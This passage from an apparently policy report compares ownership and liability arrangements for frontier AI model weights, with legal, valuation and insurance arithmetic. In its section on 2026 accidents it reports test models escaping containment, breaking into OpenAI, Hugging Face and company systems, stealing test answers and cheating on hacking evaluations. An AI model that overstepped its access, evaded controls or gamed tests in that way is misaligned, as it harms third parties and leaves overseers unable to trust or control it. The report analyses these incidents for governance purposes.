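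DeHaven's objection to the bill fits *Horne* closely. He notes that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that the state already owned or controlled, whereas no government owned AI models. The bill's opening section seems written to anticipate this objection, since it declares AI "a public resource". The bill's legal case depends heavily on that claim, because a court that rejected it would probably treat the stock as private property, like the raisins in *Horne*, rather than as a public resource, like oysters.

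Opponents could also argue that the tax is an unconstitutional direct tax. The Constitution requires direct taxes, which traditionally include taxes on property, to be divided among the states by population, and a tax on a handful of firms in a few states could not meet that rule. Sanders's drafters call theirs an excise on AI activity, but once a company qualifies, it owes half of its stock however much AI business it does.

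Supporters have one useful precedent on who may sue. In 2008 the government took almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG as a condition of rescuing it. A large shareholder sued over the dilution, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Starr International v. United States* that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. Shareholders in AI companies might face the same obstacle, though the companies would have strong reason to sue before the commission's directors arrived.

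The bill looks legally vulnerable. If a court found a taking, the government would owe the companies roughly the value of what it took, defeating the plan's purpose. A much smaller tax that companies could pay in either stock or cash would be safer.

### Putting a price on weights

Congress could take a model's weights without taking the company that trained it. The government would still owe compensation, because the weights are a trade secret, but it would owe far less than for the whole company, since investors in OpenAI are mostly paying for future models. None of the three usual methods of appraising property works well for weights.

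Comparable sales can't be used to value a frontier model because nobody sells the weights by themselves. Replacing the model might cost about $1.1 billion, the projected price of a leading training run in 2026. That figure excludes the research behind the run, and a successful model can be worth much more than it cost.

The remaining method is to estimate future profits. If a model earns *M* dollars a month and its earnings shrink by a fraction *d* each month, its future earnings total *M*/*d*. With *M* at $400 million, the model is worth $4 billion if *d* is 10 percent and $2 billion if *d* is 20 percent. Open models catch up with the leaders in about three months, so nobody can be sure which rate is right. Each month of delay before the taking lowers the price by a fraction *d*.

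The government could take a copy of the weights and let the developer keep the original. Compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. If officials kept the copy secret and used it only for, say, military planning, the developer might lose little beyond that one customer. If the government published the copy or sold it to the developer's clients, it would destroy most of the model's value and owe more compensation.

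Without the developer's staff and data, the government would also struggle to keep a taken model up to date, and an open model would match it within months. Taking weights therefore makes sense for stopping a particular danger or preserving a particular system, but very little sense as a way to give the public a lasting share in AI.

### A shared developer for several countries

Countries without a frontier developer have nothing to nationalise. Abecassis and colleagues discuss what they call bridge powers, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the larger European states. These countries can import closed models, use open ones, back a national champion or build a model together. The paper recommends a joint developer because the cost of training doesn't grow with the number of users, so twenty countries can share that cost.

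Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, which suggests that a joint project could find staff if it paid them well enough. Chips are scarcer in those countries. According to the data the paper uses, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, which would considerably increase the supply outside the United States and China if they are completed on time.

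Their case against relying on open models has weakened. They put these models' lag at more than six months in their comparison but mention elsewhere that it can be as short as three, close to where it stood in December 2026. However, their warning that security agencies might stop open releases looks better founded since Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions and reports emerged that Beijing might restrict exports.

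CERN and Airbus are both cited as precedents for public ownership, but they would lead to very different rights over weights. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a treaty organisation funded by its member states. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results, so an AI laboratory under the same rules would release every model, however dangerous. Airbus began as a French and German project and became a company with governments among its shareholders. It sells aircraft without giving away its designs. A multinational AI developer set up like Airbus could keep its weights closed and guarantee each member access. This would be the safer structure to copy, with a treaty stating which members may veto a release or sale and what a departing member may take.

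### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership internationally without any government taking over. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and people and governments everywhere would buy their shares. A single country might own up to 20 percent. The host government would still set safety rules and could block a product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

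He describes this as close to the current system, which is its main practical advantage. Rival governments could buy a stake instead of racing, and wealthy shareholders everywhere would have a reason to defend the company's property rights. He adds that international bodies are slow and that, as far as was publicly known in 2025, no government ran a frontier project.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, 4.2 percent of humanity would own it all, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

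The calculation is right, but it doesn't show who loses. An American without savings would have an equal stake in the national project but none in Bostrom's company. Most of the world's population would have no stake under either plan unless a government or charity bought shares for them. Bostrom's illustration also gives founders shares with 1,000 votes each, which would concentrate control much more than profit. The six-dollar dividend from OpenAI's proposed donation would reach more poor Americans than the right to buy stock.

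The promises Bostrom wants from governments would also be hard to keep. Sanders's bill is the kind of special tax he wants them to renounce, and one Congress can repeal another's pledge. He suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that their governments could seize them if the US broke its word. That would deter the US only if the centres held something valuable, and a government that seized one running the company's best model might also get the weights.

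## Comparing the safety incentives of each arrangement

A company, a board of trustees or a government ministry could look after the same model well or badly. Four questions help predict how well each would do it: who pays if the model does harm, who can stop or change it, what the holder gains by moving faster, and who outside can inspect it. The table gives the answers for each arrangement in its typical form.

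| Arrangement | Who pays for harm | Who can stop or change the model | Gain from moving faster | Who outside can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, closed weights | The company, up to what it owns | The company | Customers, investors and staff | Whomever the company admits |
| Open release | Mostly the victims | Nobody, once copies spread | Users and reputation for the developer | Anyone, but only the finished model |
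| Members-only consortium | The consortium, and its members if the contract makes them liable | Members, by vote | Smaller, unless members compete with outsiders | Outsiders the contract admits |
| Trust | The trust or the company, and trustees only for breach of duty | Trustees, within their powers | Nothing for the trustees, but often a lot for the company | Trustees and their experts |
| Utility regulation | The company, which may pass costs on to customers | The company and the regulator | Smaller if prices are capped | The regulator |
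| Public ownership | Taxpayers, if the state allows claims | The government | An advantage over rival states | Legislators, courts and auditors, unless secrecy rules stop them |

### An illustration: the $500 billion harm

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets can buy a safety measure that cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average the measure prevents 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million of damage, which is its value to society. But shareholders don't have to pay the company's debts themselves, so victims can collect at most $100 billion. The measure is therefore worth only 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million to the owners. If it costs $300 million, a developer that cares only about money won't buy it, even though buying it would leave society $200 million better off.

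The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. In general,

value of the measure to the holder = Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where Δ*p* is the cut in the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that victims win their case, *H* is the harm and *A* is what the holder can lose.

The cap matters less for the richest developers than the example suggests. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), so on paper its shareholders could lose the full $500 billion. But much of that value is expected profit, which would shrink after a disaster, and even $1.5 trillion would cover only 15 percent of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic. The cap is severe for small firms. A start-up worth $1 billion that fine-tunes an open model would value the same measure at $1 million.

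For a rich developer, *q* may be the bigger weakness. Someone hurt by a cyberattack would have to identify the attacker, show which model helped, and usually prove that the developer was careless. If victims succeed one time in four, the measure in the example is worth $25 million to the developer, one-twentieth of its value to society.

### Liability, insurance and licences

Strict liability makes the holder pay whether or not it was careless, as the mill owner in *Rylands v Fletcher* had to. Victims no longer need to prove fault, so *q* rises, but the cap on losses does not change.

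Compulsory insurance raises the cap. Suppose the law makes the developer carry $200 billion of cover. An insurer that can see the safety measure working should cut the premium by 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million, which brings the developer's total reason to buy it to $300 million. With the same invented figures:

| Rule | Most that victims can collect | Worth of the measure to the developer |
|---|---|---|
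| Victims must prove fault and win one case in four | $100 billion | $25 million |
| Strict liability, and victims always win | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Strict liability plus $200 billion of insurance | $300 billion | $300 million |
| Full payment for the harm | $500 billion | $500 million |

Insurance helps only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise everyone pays the same premium, and insured developers have even less reason to take care than uninsured ones. Insurers are also promising outside inspectors, because they lose money if they inspect poorly.

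The insurance market could not supply $200 billion of cover today. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm for insurers, cost them around $100 billion in today's money, and they had a century of storm records to help them price the risk. American nuclear operators, whose industry has had compulsory cover since 1957, can together draw on roughly $16 billion per accident. AI developers could probably arrange something similar, which would cover ordinary accidents but leave the public to pay for catastrophes.

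Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts use smaller incidents to close the gap. If a developer's model causes minor damage in circumstances that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the catastrophic harm that victims could not have collected. In the illustration, an incident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the $500 billion harm would add 0.001 × $400 billion = $400 million, which the developer could still pay. However, a judge would find it hard to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

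Under licensing, a regulator forbids an activity until the holder has taken the required measures. Licensing therefore doesn't depend on the holder's wealth or on anyone suing, which makes it the best of these tools for harms too large to compensate. But the regulator has to know which measures work, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone does yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A developer's training may also have taught its models only to do well on the tests.

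All of these rules can apply to whoever controls a model, regardless of who holds title to it. The international conventions on nuclear accidents already do this by making the plant's operator liable, whoever designed the reactor. A law on weights could bind the holder of the management and exclusion rights, meaning whoever can modify the model and decide who uses it. A company couldn't then escape the duty by moving its weights into a subsidiary or a trust that it still controlled in practice.

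Open release is awkward because it gives those rights to everybody. The duty would have to apply to whoever publishes the model, for example by requiring them to insure against its misuse for several years. Some large companies might manage this, but a university probably could not, so the rule would need to exempt models below some level of capability.

### Closed developers and their accidents in 2026

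OpenAI's accident in July is the clearest test of who bears the harm from a closed model and who can stop it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. They were trying to steal the test answers, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

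Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. Until then, Hugging Face was paying to investigate an accident it had no part in. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. By late November, other people were suing AI companies for losing control of their models.

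Closed weights had one advantage here, since OpenAI could stop its model and change how it ran tests. But there had been warnings in May, when agents used the same internal software to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July, when they caused an outage. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, which means it already had a better safeguard than the one protecting outsiders from its experiments.

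Anthropic's record is similar. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because an outside partner had misconfigured a test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January, which that search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

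Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic published this itself. Less open companies may have had accidents nobody knows about, so a long public record of incidents is poor evidence that a developer is worse than its rivals. The fourth incident is good evidence for outside review, because it surfaced when Anthropic had to show its files to someone else.

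### Who decides what outsiders may see

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and lets METR criticise them. METR's verdicts have been mixed from the start. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low.

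Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse, as a security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

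The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it removed nothing, but readers have to rely on the goodwill of the company under review.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, and perhaps even safety-related, but it shows that competition limits inspection as well as caution. METR could still publish its conclusions, including one in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's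 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly an employee's access. So far all of this is voluntary. A law that guaranteed such access, and let evaluators report privately to a regulator what they can't publish, would change the answer to the fourth question without a change in ownership.

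### Pledges and the race

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, once committed the company to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In an exchange quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. The company has made real sacrifices, but it could abandon a pledge as soon as keeping it became expensive, because nobody outside had the right to enforce it.

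On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed, from campaigners who want to pause AI to technologists who want to speed it up, which suggests that they agreed on little else. Their charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is half right, since Anthropic did weaken them but announced the new policy openly. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) criticises the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct, but doesn't show that its rivals are safer.

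Twelve days later Anthropic revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. One reader asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs, which is hard for outsiders to do.

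A delay costs the company far more than it costs society, because most of the lost sales would go to competitors selling much the same service. If being late cost Anthropic 5 percent of its third-quarter sales, it would lose $840 million, which is more than the safety measure in the illustration is worth even to society. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that responsible companies can counteract it by attracting staff and customers whom rivals then compete for. He thinks pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants legislation that includes required risk assessments, audits and speed limits.

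The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the delay but modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei is more optimistic about how quickly the technical problems can be solved. Whoever is right, six weeks is about what a leading company will give up by itself, and many people worried about the risk are asking for a lot more.

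### Guarding weights against theft

Private owners have a strong reason to protect their weights from competitors. Based on the figures used earlier to price a model, a thief who sold the same service could destroy roughly $2 billion to $4 billion of the owner's future earnings, enough to justify heavy spending on guards and encryption.

A private owner has much less commercial reason to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service than from a competitor. Spies who steal a model to plan cyberattacks are not trying to sell a rival product, so the owner may lose no customers, and the victims of the attacks bear almost all of the loss. Left to itself, a company will therefore tend to spend too little on stopping the thieves who might do the most harm.

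RAND, an American research institute, published the usual yardstick in 2024. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should defeat:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort
3. organised criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hackers
5. those states' top-priority operations

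RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and make it hard to move large files off the network. It expects the top security level to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies.

Developers' positions on this scale are mostly self-reported. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it was mainly guarding against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly level three. Its new controls included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels to set targets for its own models. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training partly for the sake of weight security, which implies that it thought its protection was still inadequate for the next model. The accidents of 2026 are another concern,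 since a laboratory that struggles to contain its own models may also struggle to stop skilled hackers.

A legislature could reasonably require level four security for any model above some threshold of danger and pay part of the cost, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the company's customers. The same requirement should apply to a consortium, trust or ministry that holds such a model, because its copy would attract the same thieves.

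### Open release

A developer that publishes its weights saves most of the cost of guarding them but can't fix problems later. It also rarely pays for harm, because it can blame whoever removed the safeguards. That person is often anonymous or poor, so both *q* and *A* are close to zero.

Open release allows better inspection than any other arrangement. Anyone can test K3, including people Moonshot would never have given access, and no company can redact what they find. But they can examine only the finished model. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and outsiders would need logs and internal records to reconstruct them. Many inspectors also can't do much about a bad result except warn people and try to do better with the next model.

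Developers have less incentive to rush in one respect, since a published model earns less per user. But a developer that is behind can win attention by publishing quickly, as Moonshot did with K3.

### A consortium of members

A members-only consortium could have either the best or the worst incentives of any private holder, depending on whether its contract makes members liable for the harm the model causes. Suppose twenty companies with $100 billion each share a model and agree that victims may collect the full amount from any of them. Together they have $2 trillion at stake, so the safety measure is worth its full $500 million to them. If they instead set up a separate company whose only asset is a model worth $2 billion, the measure is worth only $2 million to that company. Lawyers will normally recommend the separate company. A legislator who wants the stronger incentive has to require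 members to share liability or make them insure the company properly.

Members of a consortium may leave safety to each other. In a consortium of twenty, a member that spends its own money on better security gets only a twentieth of the benefit, so the consortium should pay for security from common fees. How much a consortium gains from releasing new versions quickly depends on what its members use the model for. Hospitals that share a model for reading scans can wait six months for the next version, while software companies that compete with Anthropic's customers probably feel they can't.

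### Trustees and regulated companies

Trustees gain nothing from beating competitors to a new model, which is the main reason to give them a veto. But they also aren't liable for a catastrophe unless they breached a duty, so their care depends on conscience, reputation and who can sue them. They may be too cautious, since people will blame them for a harmful model they approved but rarely for a useful one they held back.

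Keeping trustees informed is a harder problem. Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's foundation depend largely on the companies they oversee for information, and the foundation also has a large stake in OpenAI to protect. But a company can show trustees confidential evidence without its rivals seeing it, which it can't do with a public reviewer, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's work wouldn't apply. To use this advantage, trustees need a right to see what the evaluators saw.

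Utility regulation can reduce the gain from speed, because a company whose prices are capped earns less from a short lead. If the regulator also lets the company recover safety spending through its prices, the company has less reason to skimp on it. Customers could then end up paying for the company's mistakes too, so regulators generally refuse to let utilities recover fines this way. A duty to serve also works against safety if it slows the withdrawal of a faulty model. The duty needs an exception that lets the company switch the model off first and justify the decision afterwards.

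### Governments as owners

A government can pay for almost any harm, so the cap in the illustration hardly affects it, but it may not choose to pay. In the 1950s the United States tested nuclear weapons in Nevada, and people who lived downwind later sued over their cancers. In *Allen v. United States* (1987) a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the law shields the government's policy decisions from lawsuits. Congress did not create a compensation fund until 1990, with payments of $50,000 each. A public AI developer would need a statute that waives this immunity from the beginning.

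States also race to build powerful AI. Amodei has called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A defence ministry would feel that pressure at least as strongly as he does, without the financial restraint of quarterly accounts. It could also classify its accidents, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within weeks of finding them. Secrecy makes theft harder and hides useful ideas from rivals, but it removes most outside inspection.

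A government that owns a model may have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. A government that owns an AI model should likewise have one agency run it and another, reporting to the legislature, decide whether it is safe.

Public staff can have the same kinds of accidents as companies. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards were off. It disclosed the incident promptly, as a body with a duty to inform the public should, but it was testing another organisation's model and had less reason to hide the incident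 than an owner would.

### Duties that bind any holder

The European Union's AI Act is the most important law that applies however a model is owned. It regulates "providers", meaning companies, public authorities and any other bodies that develop a model and put it on the European market. A trust, a consortium or a Swiss university that did so would be a provider, just as Anthropic is.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk", and their providers have further duties:

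- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce the risks they find
- to report serious incidents to the authorities
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3 percent of annual turnover is about $2 billion. Skipping a $300 million measure would lose money on average if it raised the chance of the maximum fine by more than 15 percentage points. A €15 million fine would be a far heavier penalty for a university, relative to its means.

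The Act has two relevant gaps. It mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act also drops its security commitments for any model less capable than one already free to download. That makes sense for any one model, since thieves could simply download a better one, but it means that each open release can lower the security expected of other models.

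American law requires less of AI developers. California's SB 53 makes the largest ones publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

Neither law covers military models well. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, so a European defence ministry that built its own frontier model could avoid the duties other developers have. A legislature that chose public ownership would have to write equivalent duties into the law creating the programme and appoint inspectors with the security clearance to enforce them.

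## Choosing an arrangement for three example models

The three models below and their dollar figures are imaginary. Anyone deciding about a real model should use their own figures, because some of the answers depend on them.

- The Frisian model is a small one that a university trained to work well in the Frisian language. Open models already match it at everything else.
- The general model belongs to a company worth $20 billion. It is five months ahead of the best open model, and tests found no dangerous ability.
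- The hacking model belongs to a company worth $300 billion. It can break into well-defended networks, and in one version of the case it can also help people make biological weapons.

Both companies have trustees who can veto a release. The calculations use the formula for net harm from the discussion of release, and now also subtract *g*, the monthly gains from privacy, research and lower prices:

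net harm = (*h* − *b* − *g*) × *L*

| Model and estimate | Misuse harm a month (*h*) | Harm prevented a month (*b*) | Other gains a month (*g*) | Months ahead (*L*) | Net harm of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, low | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million | 5 | −$500 million |
| General, high | $400 million | $50 million | $150 million | 5 | $1 billion |
| Hacking, low | $600 million | $500 million | $200 million | 6 | −$600 million |
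| Hacking, high | $2 billion | $300 million | $200 million | 6 | $9 billion |
| Hacking and biology, low | $700 million | $500 million | $200 million | 6 | $0 |
| Hacking and biology, high | $12 billion | $300 million | $200 million | 6 | $69 billion |

The biology rows add a monthly chance that a release enables a $10 trillion pandemic, which is 1 in 100,000 in the low estimate and 1 in 1,000 in the high one.

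### The Frisian model

Publishing the weights would end only the university's trade secret protection, a small legal loss because nobody was trying to steal the weights. Training the 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens of text took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

The taxpayers who paid for the model and the Frisian writers whose text makes it different from other models have the strongest claims. A writer whose book the model can reproduce may also have a legal claim, so the university should try to extract long passages from the model before it publishes anything.

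Since anyone can already download an equally capable model, *L* is zero and the release adds no harm. If that comparison is wrong and the model is one month ahead, with misuse costing $500,000 a month, the release does $500,000 of harm. The gains may last two years, because it could take that long for anyone else to build a good Frisian model. At $50,000 a month, they total $1.2 million, so the net benefit is between $700,000 and $1.2 million.

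The university's own incentive to be careful is weak. If it has $5 million to lose, a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100,000 to society but only $5,000 to the university. The funder can fix this by making tests and documentation a condition of the grant.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would lead to the same answer. The guide, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. A green model can be released with fully open weights, good documentation and a channel for feedback. A yellow one needs a staged or restricted release, and a red one should stay unreleased until its developer re-evaluates it. Models much less capable than the best closed models get lighter checks. The Frisian model is green, so everyone gets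 the rights to query, copy and modify it, and nobody keeps the right to exclude others.

### The general model

The company has a strong trade secret claim as long as it keeps the weights closed. Training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's rules for models with systemic risk apply. The company would still have to test and report if it published the weights.

The company's strongest claim is to recover its costs. If it spent $500 million and earns $150 million a month above the cost of serving customers, that would take a little over three months. Customers can claim steady access on equal terms. Authors can claim payment, but that has little bearing on who should hold the weights.

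The two estimates of net harm point in opposite directions. If they are equally likely, publishing on the first day does an expected 0.5 × $1 billion − 0.5 × $500 million = $250 million of harm. Testing first does better, even with an imperfect test:

- A one-month test that is right 80 percent of the time leaves four months of lead. The expected benefit is 0.5 × (0.8 × $400 million − 0.2 × $800 million) = $80 million.
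- A two-month test that is right 90 percent of the time leaves three months. The expected benefit is 0.5 × (0.9 × $300 million − 0.1 × $600 million) = $105 million.

The company should therefore sell the model as a service for two months and then publish it if it passes testing. The service is part of the test because abuse of hosted models may show how people misuse downloaded ones, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Public testers should also try to remove the safeguards. Benchmark scores alone would not be enough, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

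By then the company would have earned $300 million and would need $200 million more from hosting agreements and loyal customers. If it thinks that unlikely, it can keep the weights closed. A law that forced it to publish them would destroy a trade secret and probably require compensation.

The company has a modest financial incentive to make the model safe. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $50 million to society. If victims win one case in four and the company then loses $20 billion, the precaution is worth 0.001 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $5 million to the company. After publication it is worth almost nothing to the company, so the trustees need their veto before the release.

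### The hacking model

Of the three models, the law protects this one best because its secrecy is worth billions, but the government can also restrict it. The strongest claim belongs to people outside the company who would suffer from an attack and have no say in how the company runs the model. Software maintainers come next, because they can use the model to find flaws before criminals do.

There are reasonable arguments for the low estimate. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Good AI tools for deception have also existed for years without transforming criminals' operations. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks that publishing Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 would have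 sped up attacks without changing their nature. He wrote this before a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, and afterwards he mostly stood by it but admitted he was nervous.

Newer evidence supports the high estimate. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing. An attempt on Google Chrome with a similar budget failed. A criminal would still have to lure people to the page, and the researchers make no claim about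 the overall balance between attack and defence.

Given this evidence, even odds between the high and low estimates seem fair. The expected net harm from release is then 0.5 × $9 billion − 0.5 × $600 million = $4.2 billion. To justify release, the company would have to be about 94 percent sure that the low estimate is right.

The biology version is easier to decide, because even the low estimate shows no gain. But comparison with public models is not enough to justify a release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did about as well as other leading open models on a test of practical biology in 2025, so its release added little. Yet the best models on that test were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and Tse and colleagues warn that small additions like this one can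 add up. For biology, the rule should be absolute, with no release while the model can give serious help, whatever rivals have published.

The holder has $300 billion to lose and a strong reason to keep out competitors, but less reason to keep out foreign spies. It can also slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that when the company delayed its latest frontier model in November 2026, its chief executive said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. He could also have ended it early. The hacking model therefore needs a legal minimum for security and a veto held outside management.

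### Combining arrangements and changing them over time

| Right | Frisian model | General model | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Anyone | All customers on equal terms, then anyone | Customers with filters, and vetted defenders without them |
| Copy | Anyone | The company, then anyone | The company |
| Modify and set safeguards | Each holder, for its own copy | The company, then each holder | The company, above a legal minimum |
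| Shut others out | Nobody | The company on published grounds, then nobody | The company, with an outside reviewer |
| Transfer | Nobody has exclusive control to sell | The company, until release | The company, if the trustees agree |

The hacking model is private property governed partly by trustees and partly by utility rules. Real models already combine arrangements in this way. In June 2026 Anthropic owned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its trustees chose some of its directors, and the Commerce Department decided by order who could use the models. The Next Web calls that order the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

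The version without biological ability could also follow a timetable:

| Time | Who may query | Who may copy | Who can stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | Public testers and vetted defenders | The company | Trustees and the regulator |
| Months two to six | Customers too, with hacking requests filtered | The company | Trustees and the regulator |
| End of month six | The same people, during a new test | The company and public testers | Trustees, after reading the test report |
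| After a pass | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |

The wait gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's vetted programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open model appeared about five months later. But the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can guide attackers until users install it.

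If no developer may publish for six months, no comparable open model arrives and *L* does not shrink, so the passage of time alone can't make release safe. The new test should check what the model can do now and whether users have installed fixes for the flaws it found at the start. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes, which includes moving from a service to a download.

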